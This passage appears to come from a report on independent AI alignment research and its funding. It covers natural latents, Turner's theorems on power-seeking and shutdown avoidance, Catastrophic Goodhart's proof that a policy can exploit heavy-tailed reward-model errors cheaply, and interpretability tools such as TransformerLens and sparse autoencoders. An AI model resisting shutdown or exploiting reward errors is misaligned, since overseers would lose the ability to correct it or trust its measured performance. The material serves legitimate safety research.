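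Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times without knowing its bias, the long-run share of heads. X₁ is the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. If the first half has 400 heads, the second half will probably have about 400 too. But once the bias is known, the first half doesn't help predict the second, so the bias satisfies mediation. It also roughly satisfies redundancy, because either half alone is enough to estimate the bias, typically to within about 0.02. The standard error of the share of heads in 500 flips is at most √(0.25/500), or about 0.022.

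Other quantities fail one condition or the other. The result of the tenth flip fails redundancy, because it can't be determined from the second half. Whether the coin favours heads usually passes redundancy, since both halves tend to give the same answer, but it fails mediation, because two coins that both favour heads can still have very different biases.

Even the bias meets the conditions only approximately. Five hundred flips can't determine its fifth decimal place, so the exact bias isn't strictly redundant. Rounding it makes redundancy easier to achieve but weakens mediation. If a nearly fair coin's bias is known only to lie in a range 0.1 wide, the shares of heads in the two halves still have a correlation of about 0.6, because both depend on the digits lost in rounding. The quality of a natural latent therefore depends on how much error a given use can tolerate. Wentworth and Lorell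 also note that their error bound gets worse as the number of observations grows, which is why it helps to treat 1,000 flips as two halves.

#### The main theorem

The main theorem compares two latents over the same observations, X₁ and X₂. If latent M satisfies mediation and latent R satisfies redundancy, then M determines R. This is because R can be worked out from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, so it is information they share, and M accounts for everything they share. When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about R that remains after learning M is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

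Wentworth and Lorell calculate this for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. M is the bias, and R is the median of a batch of 1,000 flips, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. A second batch usually has the same median unless the bias is very close to one half. Knowing the second median leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first. Mediation holds exactly here, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

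To apply the theorem to AI, Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each uses a latent that satisfies mediation, but the two may otherwise be completely different. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it, so her concept can be translated into his. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent over distant chunks of the gas. Any other model that fully explains what those chunks have in common must therefore contain the temperature in some form.

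They also prove that Alice has no other way to get this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each trivially accounts for whatever it shares with the other. Alice's latent has to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone to be translatable in both cases, and this is the redundancy condition.

The guarantee is limited, since an exact natural latent exists only when X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that each of them determines, and many pairs of observations have no such quantity. It also requires Bob's latent to explain the whole connection between the two observations. Even then, the theorem doesn't provide a practical method for finding the translation inside a neural network, and Wentworth and Lorell say that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. They expect many systems to settle on natural latents because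 these are the smallest summaries that explain the connection between observations, but they offer this as an intuition and don't prove it.

#### Criticism and evidence

The mathematics of natural abstractions was much looser when Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed it in March 2023. Wentworth had spread his work over many posts and stated most of his definitions, theorems and proofs informally, which made it easy to confuse conjectures with results. The reviewers wrote formal proofs of two of his theorems. They also separated two claims that readers often confused, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that many systems learn similar abstractions, and the second is that a particular mathematical description, based on redundant information, captures those abstractions.

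They criticized the theory, its usefulness for alignment and Wentworth's methods. Several key claims lacked theoretical support, and the results did not address how a system represents its abstractions internally. The critics also doubted that theory was a good way to find out whether different systems learn similar abstractions. Almost two years after Wentworth announced his project, major empirical tests were still missing.

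Wentworth mostly agreed about the missing theoretical support. He admitted being overexcited about one claim and wrongly assuming, from his intuitions about physics, that the shared quantities would usually be small. He defended his informal style, arguing that researchers who don't yet know the right formalism should sketch their ideas at the level they do understand. Another researcher, who had studied the work in 2022, credited him with good intuitions and a plan for the whole alignment problem, but found his technical ideas oversold on close inspection. This assessment was much less favorable than the references Hubinger had received two years earlier.

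In January 2024 the fund gave Wentworth $200,000 for another year. Zhang and colleagues report that he planned to build products to get feedback and bridge the gap between theory and practice. Lawrence Chan, one of the three reviewers, was also a guest manager of the fund around this time, so the managers probably knew of these criticisms, but their report doesn't explain how they weighed them.

*Natural Latents* addresses the complaint about rigour with full proofs and explicit error bounds, but not the one about testing. Its numerical example is a calculation about coins, and it contains no experiment on a trained model. For evidence that minds converge, Wentworth and Lorell cite other people's work, including a sparse autoencoder paper by Hoagy Cunningham, another LTFF grantee, and colleagues, and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues of similarities between neural networks. They also point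 out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be very hard unless they already had some idea which things were likely to have names.

The evidence from neural networks is mixed. Chan, Lang and Jenner cite a study by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda in which networks learned different representations even with the same architecture and the same order of training data. The *Natural abstractions* entry in an online survey of alignment research estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on the programme. It also lists related theories by Garrabrant and by Sam Eisenstat, so Wentworth's questions have drawn in other theorists.

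### Side effects and power-seeking

Turner was a doctoral student at Oregon State University when the LTFF gave him $30,000 in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021. He had been supporting himself with a teaching assistantship and wanted more time for research. Like other doctoral students, he counts as an institutional researcher, although the fund paid him personally.

Turner's first project was about side effects. An AI system told to make paperclips should make a few thousand and leave the rest of the world alone, but it is hard to write down which changes count as harmful. His method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. Breaking a machine makes some goals unreachable, and seizing a factory makes others much easier, so the agent would be penalised for both.

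Oliver Habryka recommended Turner's 2019 grant even though he thought work on measuring side effects was very unlikely to make much progress on what he saw as the core problems. In the EA Funds report, he praised the way Turner worked, including reviewing mathematics textbooks in public and asking for criticism early. He added that he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one of this size, if other alignment researchers hadn't endorsed the work. By September 2020 he was more open to the approach, partly because of what Turner had produced.

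The second grant was for understanding when AI designs seek power, a question close to that of the first grant. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, published it in 2021. The paper responded to a dispute between researchers who expected intelligent agents to seek resources and resist shutdown whatever their goals, and others who thought this fear came from imagining that machines have human instincts.

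The setting is a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which leads to a new state, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is optimal if no other policy earns more total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. A state's power is roughly the best reward per step the agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

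Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down is stuck in one state, where the average reward is 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has more power because it has more options. It can take the larger of two random rewards, which averages 2/3.

The main result comes from symmetry. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. It cares only about its long-run average reward, so it wants the final state with the highest reward. Of all the ways to assign four different rewards to the four states, only a quarter give shutdown the highest reward, and the agent does better by staying on in the rest. More generally, if the options after one action include a copy of all the options after another, at least as many reward functions favour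 the first action as the second.

Avoiding shutdown is useful for most goals because shutdown removes options, so an agent may avoid it without wanting power or fearing death. Turner and colleagues gave a clear answer to critics who thought the concern about power-seeking was anthropomorphic.

The assumptions leave a large gap between the theorem and real AI systems. In the basic model, the agent always knows which state it is in and acts optimally, which no trained system does in a complicated world. "Most reward functions" also means most ways of shuffling rewards among states. Developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them, and a developer who rewards shutdown highly enough will get an agent that shuts down. Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend the results to learned policies, and made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible.

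Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), closes part of this gap by extending the results to nearly optimal policies. These fall short of the best possible reward by no more than a fixed amount. If one action leads to much more power than another, a small enough shortfall doesn't change which one leads to more. With Prasad Tadepalli, a co-author of the first paper, Turner also proved a version for a broader class of decision rules that need not be optimal.

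He later doubted the focus on optimality. In forum essays from 2022 onwards, he argued that reward mainly strengthens whatever behaviour earned it during training, so a trained system need not pursue reward as a goal. He worried that readers were treating a theorem about optimal policies as a forecast about trained systems, and wrote that he sometimes imagined retracting the paper. His doubts don't affect the proofs, but they greatly weaken the theorem's implications for current AI training, which were the main reason alignment researchers cared about it.

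### Heavy-tailed reward error

Kwa and Thomas studied a narrower question about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers already use. In this method, people compare a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to score well. The reward model always makes some errors. If V is the true value of an answer and X is the error, the language model learns to maximise the proxy reward U = V + X, and may do so by finding answers with a large X.

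Developers usually limit this with a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the base model, the version that existed before this training. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities P have moved from the base model's probabilities Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The sum is over all possible answers x and is measured in nats. Staying close to the base model is meant to keep the model from finding answers where the reward model is badly wrong.

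Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that penalizing a model for diverging from its base model can fail to stop it from exploiting errors in its learned reward. This can happen if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

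For example, suppose the probability of an error greater than t is 1/t². The base model then gives an answer with an error above 10⁸ with probability 10⁻¹⁶, or practically never. Now change the model so that it gives such answers with probability 0.0001, and scale down all its other answers slightly to make room. The KL divergence is about

0.0001 × ln(0.0001 / 10⁻¹⁶) ≈ 0.003 nats,

which is a tiny charge. But the average proxy reward rises by at least 0.0001 × 10⁸ = 10,000. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the true value of the answers is on average no better than before, because the change picked out answers only for their errors.

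The problem gets worse with more extreme errors. If the model instead gives answers with errors above 10¹⁰ with probability 0.00001, the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats and the gain in proxy reward rises to at least 100,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average, and for any divergence limit, however small, and any target reward, however large, some policy meets both.

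When errors are light-tailed, however, the divergence grows along with the reward, so a small divergence allows only a small gain. If the probability of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ, for example, moving the same 0.0001 of probability onto errors above 10⁸ produces a divergence of about 10,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit.

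They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a small one and a medium-sized one called Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and used Starling to score 16,000 answers written by Meta's Llama 7B-chat. The Llama answers' scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores for the random sequences were harder to interpret.

Extreme cases are hard to find by sampling, so they also used an algorithm to search for text that Starling scored unusually highly. The best text it found was so improbable under Llama that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise reward by less than 0.03. The theorem, by contrast, describes enormous gains in reward for very little divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

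Kwa and colleagues think future reward sources could have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy tails are common in real-world data. Capping the reward prevents the failure these errors can cause, but it can create other problems. For example, a trading system with a capped reward would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. They also say that the bad policies they describe are only one family among many that score well, and that training may not find them in practice.

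Gao and colleagues had earlier found that optimising too hard against small reward models lowers the true quality of answers. Light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't produce that effect, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. In their example, the reward model is right on average for answers of every quality, but its errors vary widely for middling answers and are zero for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then go to middling answers, so selecting for score brings no benefit even though the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked so far.

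The LTFF paid Kwa and Thomas $14,880 each in October 2023 for research they had already done. The paper followed in July 2024, with experiments and a third author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR AI. A retroactive grant can't cause the work it pays for, though the hope of one may encourage people to start. It lets funders see the results before paying, and here the LTFF paid for an original idea that soon led to a finished paper.

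### Infra-Bayesianism and brain-like AGI

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel, deals with agents that are much smaller than the world they reason about. A standard Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability for everything it might observe, and many learning guarantees assume that one of those hypotheses is true. But a real agent can't hold a complete description of a world that contains it. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. It might, for example, predict every even-numbered observation and leave the odd-numbered ones open. The agent then chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst case the set allows. Kosoy wants to prove that such agents learn to act well, as a foundation for proofs about alignment. MIRI and the LTFF shared the cost of her stipend, so the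 theory is only partly evidence about independent work.

Steven Byrnes studies how to make an AI system safe if it learns the way the human brain does. He divides the brain into a large part that learns during life, including the cortex, and a smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that contains innate drives and supplies something like a reward signal. On this view, developers of brain-like AI would have to write the innate drives themselves, and might do so by copying the mechanisms behind human compassion. The programme depends heavily on whether advanced AI will learn from such drives or get most of its behaviour from imitating human text. Byrnes is only partly an independent researcher. After leaving a job in physics, he worked in 2021 on money from a donor lottery, in which donors pool their gifts and a randomly chosen winner decides where the money goes. In 2022 he joined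 the Astera Institute, a research nonprofit. His work is therefore weak evidence about the LTFF, though a personal grant helped him start.

### Why theory suits independent researchers and is hard to assess

This kind of work is cheap. The LTFF's 2021 and 2024 grants to Wentworth totaled $235,000, Turner's three totaled $90,000, and Kwa and Thomas received just under $30,000 between them for the research on reward error. These sums understate the cost, because Wentworth also had money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Turner had university support. Almost all the money paid for people's time. The experiments in *Catastrophic Goodhart* took about 13 hours of computing, mostly or entirely on a single GPU. None of this research needed access to a lab's private models, so working outside a lab was little disadvantage.

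The projects took very different amounts of time. Kwa and Thomas started from a precise question about a widely used method and had a paper within a year of being paid. Turner took about two years to get the power-seeking paper from its first version to a conference publication, and his view of its relevance changed soon afterwards. Wentworth had been working on natural abstractions for more than three years when Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed it, and *Natural Latents* came out two and a half years after that. A one-year stipend ends long before anyone can judge work like Wentworth's, so the fund has to decide on a renewal with little more evidence than it had at the start.

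Assessment is also difficult because funders want more than correct mathematics. Conference reviewers can check a proof about optimal policies, but the proof doesn't show that trained systems resemble those policies, and Turner himself became sceptical that they do. *Natural Latents* has a similar problem, since Wentworth's theorem could be correct even if neural networks use concepts that don't meet its conditions.

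The LTFF's managers mostly dealt with this by asking other alignment researchers, and were open about doing so. But those researchers often share the applicant's assumptions. Hubinger described MIRI researchers as a good reference class for judging work on the theory of agents, but MIRI was also the main home of that kind of theory. Its researchers were better placed to judge whether Wentworth's work was good of its kind than whether that kind of work would help.

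Paying for research after it is done, as the fund did with Kwa and Thomas, removes some of the guesswork but suits short projects better than long ones. A retroactive funder looking at natural abstractions in 2023 would have found many posts, a few theorems that other people had made rigorous, and well-informed readers who disagreed about the value of this work.

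## Case studies in open research tools

Software is easier to judge than theory in one respect, because it is easier to see whether other researchers use it. Individuals working on their own started three open tools that are now common in interpretability research. TransformerLens lets researchers read and change a language model's internal activations, SAELens trains sparse autoencoders, and Neuronpedia is a website for browsing the features those autoencoders find. Grants to individuals paid for part of the work on each tool.

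### TransformerLens

After leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, Neel Nanda tried independent research. He found plenty of free software for running and training language models but very little for examining their internals, so in 2022 he wrote TransformerLens. He modelled its core features on Garcon, a tool he knew from Anthropic. He writes in the documentation that he wanted people without a company's infrastructure to be able to enter the field, and that many open problems need only a small model and an online notebook. The documentation doesn't list a funder for this early period.

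A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, called the activation, which every layer updates. The model computes its guess at the next word from the final token's activation after the last layer. Ordinary software returns only this guess. TransformerLens puts a named hook point at each step of the computation. The user loads a model with one command, runs a text through it and gets back the guess and a cache of the activations at all the hook points. The user can also attach a function to a hook point to alter, replace or delete the activation before the next step.

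Suppose a user wants to know how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, completes the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model favours "Mary", so its activations must somewhere encode that John is the giver. The user then changes one word to make a second prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the model favours "John". The user runs both prompts, caches the activations, and scores each run by how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John". The scores might be +3 and −3.

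The user then runs the second prompt again, but replaces one token's activation at one layer with the activation from the first prompt, a technique called activation patching. If the score rises from −3 to +2.4, the swap has restored 5.4 of the 6 points, or 90% of the difference, so that activation carries most of the information that decides the answer. The sentence has 14 tokens, counting the comma, so testing each one at all 12 layers takes 168 short runs.

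Some results are predictable. The prompts differ only in the name before "gave", so a swap there before the first layer restores the whole difference. A swap at the final "to" does nothing at that stage, because the word is the same in both prompts. After the last layer the reverse is true, since only the final token affects the guess. The runs show that in GPT-2 small, the information moves from the repeated name to the final token mostly in layers 7 and 8, counting from 0. The user can then repeat the swaps on single parts of those layers to find the ones that move it. In the current version, the name "blocks.7.hook_in" refers to the activation entering layer 7 in every model the library covers.

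### SAELens and Neuronpedia

Joseph Bloom, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) grantee who worked on decision transformers, maintained TransformerLens after Nanda. He then released SAELens, a library for training sparse autoencoders and loading ones that others have trained (Bloom and Chanin, 2024). A user picks a model and a hook point, collects activations there from a large body of text, and trains the autoencoder to rebuild each activation from a few active features. The user can then share the autoencoder so that others don't have to repeat the training. SAELens began as an extension of TransformerLens, and in 2024 the TransformerLens maintainers moved their own code for inserting autoencoders into a running model to SAELens.

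Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a game in which players wrote explanations of what individual neurons in GPT-2 small respond to. A language model scored each explanation by using it to predict the neuron's activity. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

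Lin dropped the game in early 2024, on Bloom's advice, and rebuilt the site for researchers. Each feature now has a page with the texts that activate it most strongly, the words it makes more or less likely, and an automatically written label. The label may be wrong, so users can test it by typing in new text and seeing whether the feature responds as expected. They can also search for features by meaning, or strengthen a feature while the model writes and see how the text changes. Neuronpedia runs the models on its own servers, so users don't need a GPU.

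### Who paid

Manifund gives budgets to selected people, called regrantors, who grant the money at their own discretion. Manifund and the LTFF made most of the publicly dated grants for these tools.

| Date | Recipient and purpose | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| By April 2023 | Bloom, six months on decision transformers | LTFF | $50,000 |
| July 2023 | Bloom, six months of independent research | Manifund | $25,000 |
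| July 2023 | Lin, for the Neuronpedia game | Manifund | $2,500 |
| 2023 | Lin, for Neuronpedia | "EV" | $25,000 |
| August 2023 | Bryce Meyer, for TransformerLens | LTFF | $50,000 |
| Early 2024 | Lin, for a year of Neuronpedia | LTFF | – |
| July to August 2025 | Meyer and a contributor, for TransformerLens | Manifund | about $18,000 |
| August 2025 | SAELens and related projects | Manifund | about $7,000 |

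The 2025 amounts come from Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The "EV" in a comment on Lin's application could stand for either Emergent Ventures (a grant programme) or Effective Ventures (the charity that housed the LTFF).

Austin Chen of Manifund made the $2,500 grant after Lin had built a working version without funding. Chen estimated that the same work would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market. He was confident in Lin's ability as a developer but unsure whether the site would help with AI safety, and another commenter couldn't see how naming neurons would help. Within a year Lin had abandoned the idea Chen funded, and the site became useful in a different form. This fits Nuño Sempere's finding about track records, since Lin had already founded several apps, one with over a million downloads.

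Bloom's case is harder to attribute to one grant. Manifund reports that he used its $25,000 to release SAELens, but the LTFF had already paid for his first six months, and he also took part in MATS. Manifund chose both grants as examples of its best results while raising money for 2026, so they don't show how its average grant performed.

Bloom, Lin and Curt Tigges later worked together as Decode Research, which was operating Neuronpedia by January 2025, according to the site's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025). SAELens also belongs to Decode. Their work before Decode counts as independent, and their work as Decode counts as institutional. By March 2025 Neuronpedia had also received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and OpenAI's Superalignment team. It now also lists Open Philanthropy and Anthropic as supporters. A grant to one person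 can therefore be an early stage in funding an organisation, and the LTFF's share of the credit shrinks as other funders join.

TransformerLens, by contrast, became more widely used, but its maintainers did not gain an employer. The two grants to it in the table total about $68,000 over two years.

### Who uses the tools

In May 2024, TransformerLens had 954 stars on GitHub and 216 forks, which are copies that other people make to modify. By August 2025 it had about 2,000 stars, according to SourcePulse, which tracks open-source projects. Stars are only bookmarks, so they are a rough measure of use. The number of other programs that depend on TransformerLens is a better one. Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, who supported Meyer's 2025 application on Manifund, said that more than 500 public code repositories depended on it, including some from Meta, Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

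The documentation also lists research that used the library, including the study by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda that John Wentworth's reviewers cited. Another listed paper, by a group including Nanda and Chan, was a spotlight paper at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Nanda co-wrote five of the eight works in the main list, and most of them date from 2023, so the list is weak evidence of how widely researchers use the library today.

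Use in teaching is easier to trace. ARENA, a non-university training course for people entering AI safety research, built its interpretability exercises on TransformerLens, and one of them covers the kind of sentence in the example above. Callum McDougall, who wrote the exercises, called the library invaluable to the course. University groups also publish through Neuronpedia, including Stanford's natural language processing group, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University and the MIT Media Lab.

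In March 2025, Neuronpedia held data on 11 models, with more than 60 million features and similar items and 50 million explanations. In October 2026, its home page listed 40 models, along with releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. Its 794 GitHub stars in April 2026 understate its use because most visitors never need the code.

Heavy use doesn't prove that a tool makes AI safer. Most of the data on Neuronpedia concerns sparse autoencoders, and researchers still disagree about how useful these are. One of Neuronpedia's releases is AxBench, a Stanford test of ways to steer language models. According to its title, even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Lin and Bloom recognised the risk early on and hoped that their site would help to expose the method's failures. If the method proves a dead end, the site will have helped researchers find that out sooner,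 which is useful, but less than its builders hoped for.

### Tools from universities and laboratories

nnsight is the closest university counterpart to TransformerLens. It comes from the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by David Bau at Northeastern University, and it also lets researchers read and change a model's activations. SourcePulse counted 626 stars for it in August 2025, under a third as many as TransformerLens had, but nnsight was at least a year younger. The early advantage of TransformerLens came partly from timing. Nanda filled a gap that an academic group later addressed as well, so his contribution was to give researchers a usable tool sooner.

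Anthropic released a circuit-tracing library in 2025. For a given prompt, it produces a graph showing which of a model's internal features influenced one another and the model's answer. According to Anthropic, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library as members of its fellowship programme, mentored by two of its researchers. Decode Research built the web interface on Neuronpedia, where users can make and inspect the graphs without installing anything.

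This library soon came to depend on outsiders too. It originally worked on only a few models. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) describes how Hanna, Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman of the nnsight project and David Chanin, who develops SAELens, extended it to other models by running it on nnsight. People at Meta later added support for another type of feature. The comparison between independent and institutional tools is partly artificial, since the same people contribute to several of them and the tools run on one another's code.

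Institutions have a clear advantage in producing the data. For Gemma Scope 2, a set of sparse autoencoders and related networks for its Gemma 3 models, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total. It then used Lin's site, Neuronpedia, to host the public demonstration, so the site gained data that no stipend of the LTFF's usual size could have paid for.

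### The cost of keeping them running

Grants often pay for something new, but software needs steady work after its release. TransformerLens had this problem. Nanda rewrote every supported model in one common format so that code for one model would work on the others. But each new type of model needed another rewrite, and any small difference from the original could introduce errors. The library fell behind the models people wanted to study, and requests for new ones piled up.

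In his 2025 application, Meyer proposed that the library instead run each model's original code and add hook points through an adapter, a short description of what each part of the model does. He asked for $10,000 for two months of his work and $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring, and estimated that continuing through the end of 2025 would cost $30,000. Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, paid for the first two months from his Manifund budget. Nanda disclosed that he had created the library and that some of his projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that he had funding to work full-time until the end of the year.

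He stepped back before the new version was finished. Jonah Larson, a software engineer who had worked with him at a previous job, became the main maintainer in February 2026 and released version 3.0 that April. Four people had led the project in under four years. The handover to Larson worked, but it came about through a personal connection, and no plan had guaranteed its success.

Larson (2026) reports in *TransformerLens 3.0* that version 3.0 supports 48 types of model, up from about two dozen in version 2.0, and some 9,000 individual models. Meyer had put the old total at 200. The 9,000 are models that the adapters should fit, and the maintainers keep a separate record of those they have fully checked. Larson is also building a tool that uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to draft new adapters. This could make the library less dependent on its maintainer's time, but someone will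 still have to check the drafts.

Neuronpedia came close to losing its only developer, Lin, whose grants ran out on 9 February 2024. He paid the costs himself while he waited to hear from the LTFF and OpenAI. In his Manifund proposal, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, he reported working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the programming, design, support and fundraising. He asked for $250,000 for a year. The budget included about $90,000 for taxes, plus monthly costs of $3,000 to $5,000 for servers and databases, $3,000 for contractors, and $5,000 to $7,000 for living expenses.

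In early 2025 Lin paused most new features for about two months to prepare the code for public release. Every collaboration had needed his team's time, and he wanted researchers to be able to add their own parts. Anyone can now run a private copy of the site or download its data, so the work could survive if Decode closed. Lin still expected his team to do most of the development in the near term, because outsiders would need time to learn the code.

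SAELens has developed more steadily. By 2026 it had reached version 6, and Chanin was actively working on it. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced a test with 16,000 artificial features whose true values are known, so researchers can check how well an autoencoder recovers them. The test addresses a weakness of the method, which is that nobody knows the true features of a real language model.

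Large models are a problem for all three tools. The largest open models don't fit on one GPU, and TransformerLens 3.0 launched without the old version's ability to spread a model across several. Neuronpedia had moved several of its models to nnsight by January 2026, including one with 70 billion parameters. In August it released its own engine, built on vLLM, a popular program for running models at high speed. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) reports more than 40 times the throughput of the standard library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large Chinese model. These are Lin's own measurements, but he also published the scripts he used to check the engine's output against other tools on more than 50 models.

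Companies face the same difficulty but have more engineers to deal with it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, modified a similar high-speed program to study Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, and collected three billion activations in one night. All of these tools require access to a model's parameters, so outside researchers still can't use them on the models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep private.

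## Independents and laboratories on the same problem: sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

Two teams published very similar results on sparse autoencoders in autumn 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) came out in September, from a team supported mostly by grants and training stipends. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) followed from Anthropic on 4 October. Earlier that year, a group that included several independents had found a low-compute way to steer what a language model writes, while university researchers were developing a related method.

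These cases are the closest thing in the record to a controlled comparison of independent and institutional alignment research. The control is loose because the teams read each other's posts, the independents had some institutional help, and the projects differed greatly in scale.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because many respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. It does this by giving each concept its own direction, which is a particular mix of many neurons. The directions overlap, but this causes little confusion when only a few concepts are present at once.

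A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It takes an activation x and computes a code c with one number for each feature in its dictionary. It then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its number in the code. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of M is one feature's direction, b shifts the point at which each feature becomes active, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts M and b to make this loss small:

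loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α × (sum of the numbers in c)

The squared error rewards accurate rebuilding, and the penalty on the code rewards using few features. The constant α sets the balance between them.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The codes (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both rebuild the activation exactly. With α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first code and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the second, which has only one active feature. The penalty also tends to make the autoencoder understate how active a feature is, because lowering the 5 to 4.95 adds only 0.0025 to the squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.005.

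### Where the idea came from

Neither team invented the method. Neuroscientists had long used sparse coding to study the visual cortex, and in 2022 Anthropic researchers proposed it as one of three ways to undo superposition. Later that year Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried the autoencoder version in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, published by Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. They made artificial activations out of features they had chosen, so they could check whether a method recovered those features. A simple autoencoder with the penalty did, but it struggled on real language models. Conjecture kept its code private.

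Other researchers soon repeated the experiment on artificial data. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* came with public code and mentions a separate replication by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith (credited as Logan Riggs on the 2023 paper) partly replicated Conjecture's work, as did Robert Huben. Smith then found interpretable features in a six-layer language model, and Cunningham scored such features automatically.

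Anthropic's team watched this work closely. Bricken and colleagues list the independents' interim reports in their paper and thank Cunningham, Smith, Huben and Aidan Ewart for comments. They also credit Sharkey's group with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was exploring several approaches in parallel. A member of the smaller team wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that both teams had followed Conjecture's report.

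### The two papers side by side

The smaller team was not fully independent. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid Smith, Open Philanthropy paid Huben and MATS supported Cunningham, but Sharkey had moved to Apollo Research. CoreWeave, a cloud company, supplied computing power through EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and OpenAI gave credits for its models.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
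|---|---|---|
| Authors | 5 | 24, of whom 5 were core contributors |
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, both public | One-layer model trained by Anthropic |
| Activations studied | Mainly those passed between layers | Those of the neurons inside the layer |
| Numbers per activation | 512 or 1,024 | 512 |
| Features in the main dictionary | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Largest dictionary, relative to the activation | 8 times | 256 times |
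| Activations used in training | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Main judges of interpretability | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | One human scorer and Claude |

The dictionaries differed modestly in size, but Anthropic used at least 160 times as much data. Bricken and colleagues found that more data made features sharper and easier to interpret. Each of the independents' training runs took less than an hour on one GPU.

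Cunningham and colleagues scored features automatically, much as Neuronpedia's game scored its players' explanations. GPT-4 described each feature, GPT-3.5 predicted its activity from the description, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. A feature for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and one for legal terms scored 0.19. They compared 150 features with equal numbers of directions from other methods, including random selection and standard statistical techniques. Their features scored far higher in the early layers, about the same as the best alternative by layer 4, and barely higher than the rest in the final layer.

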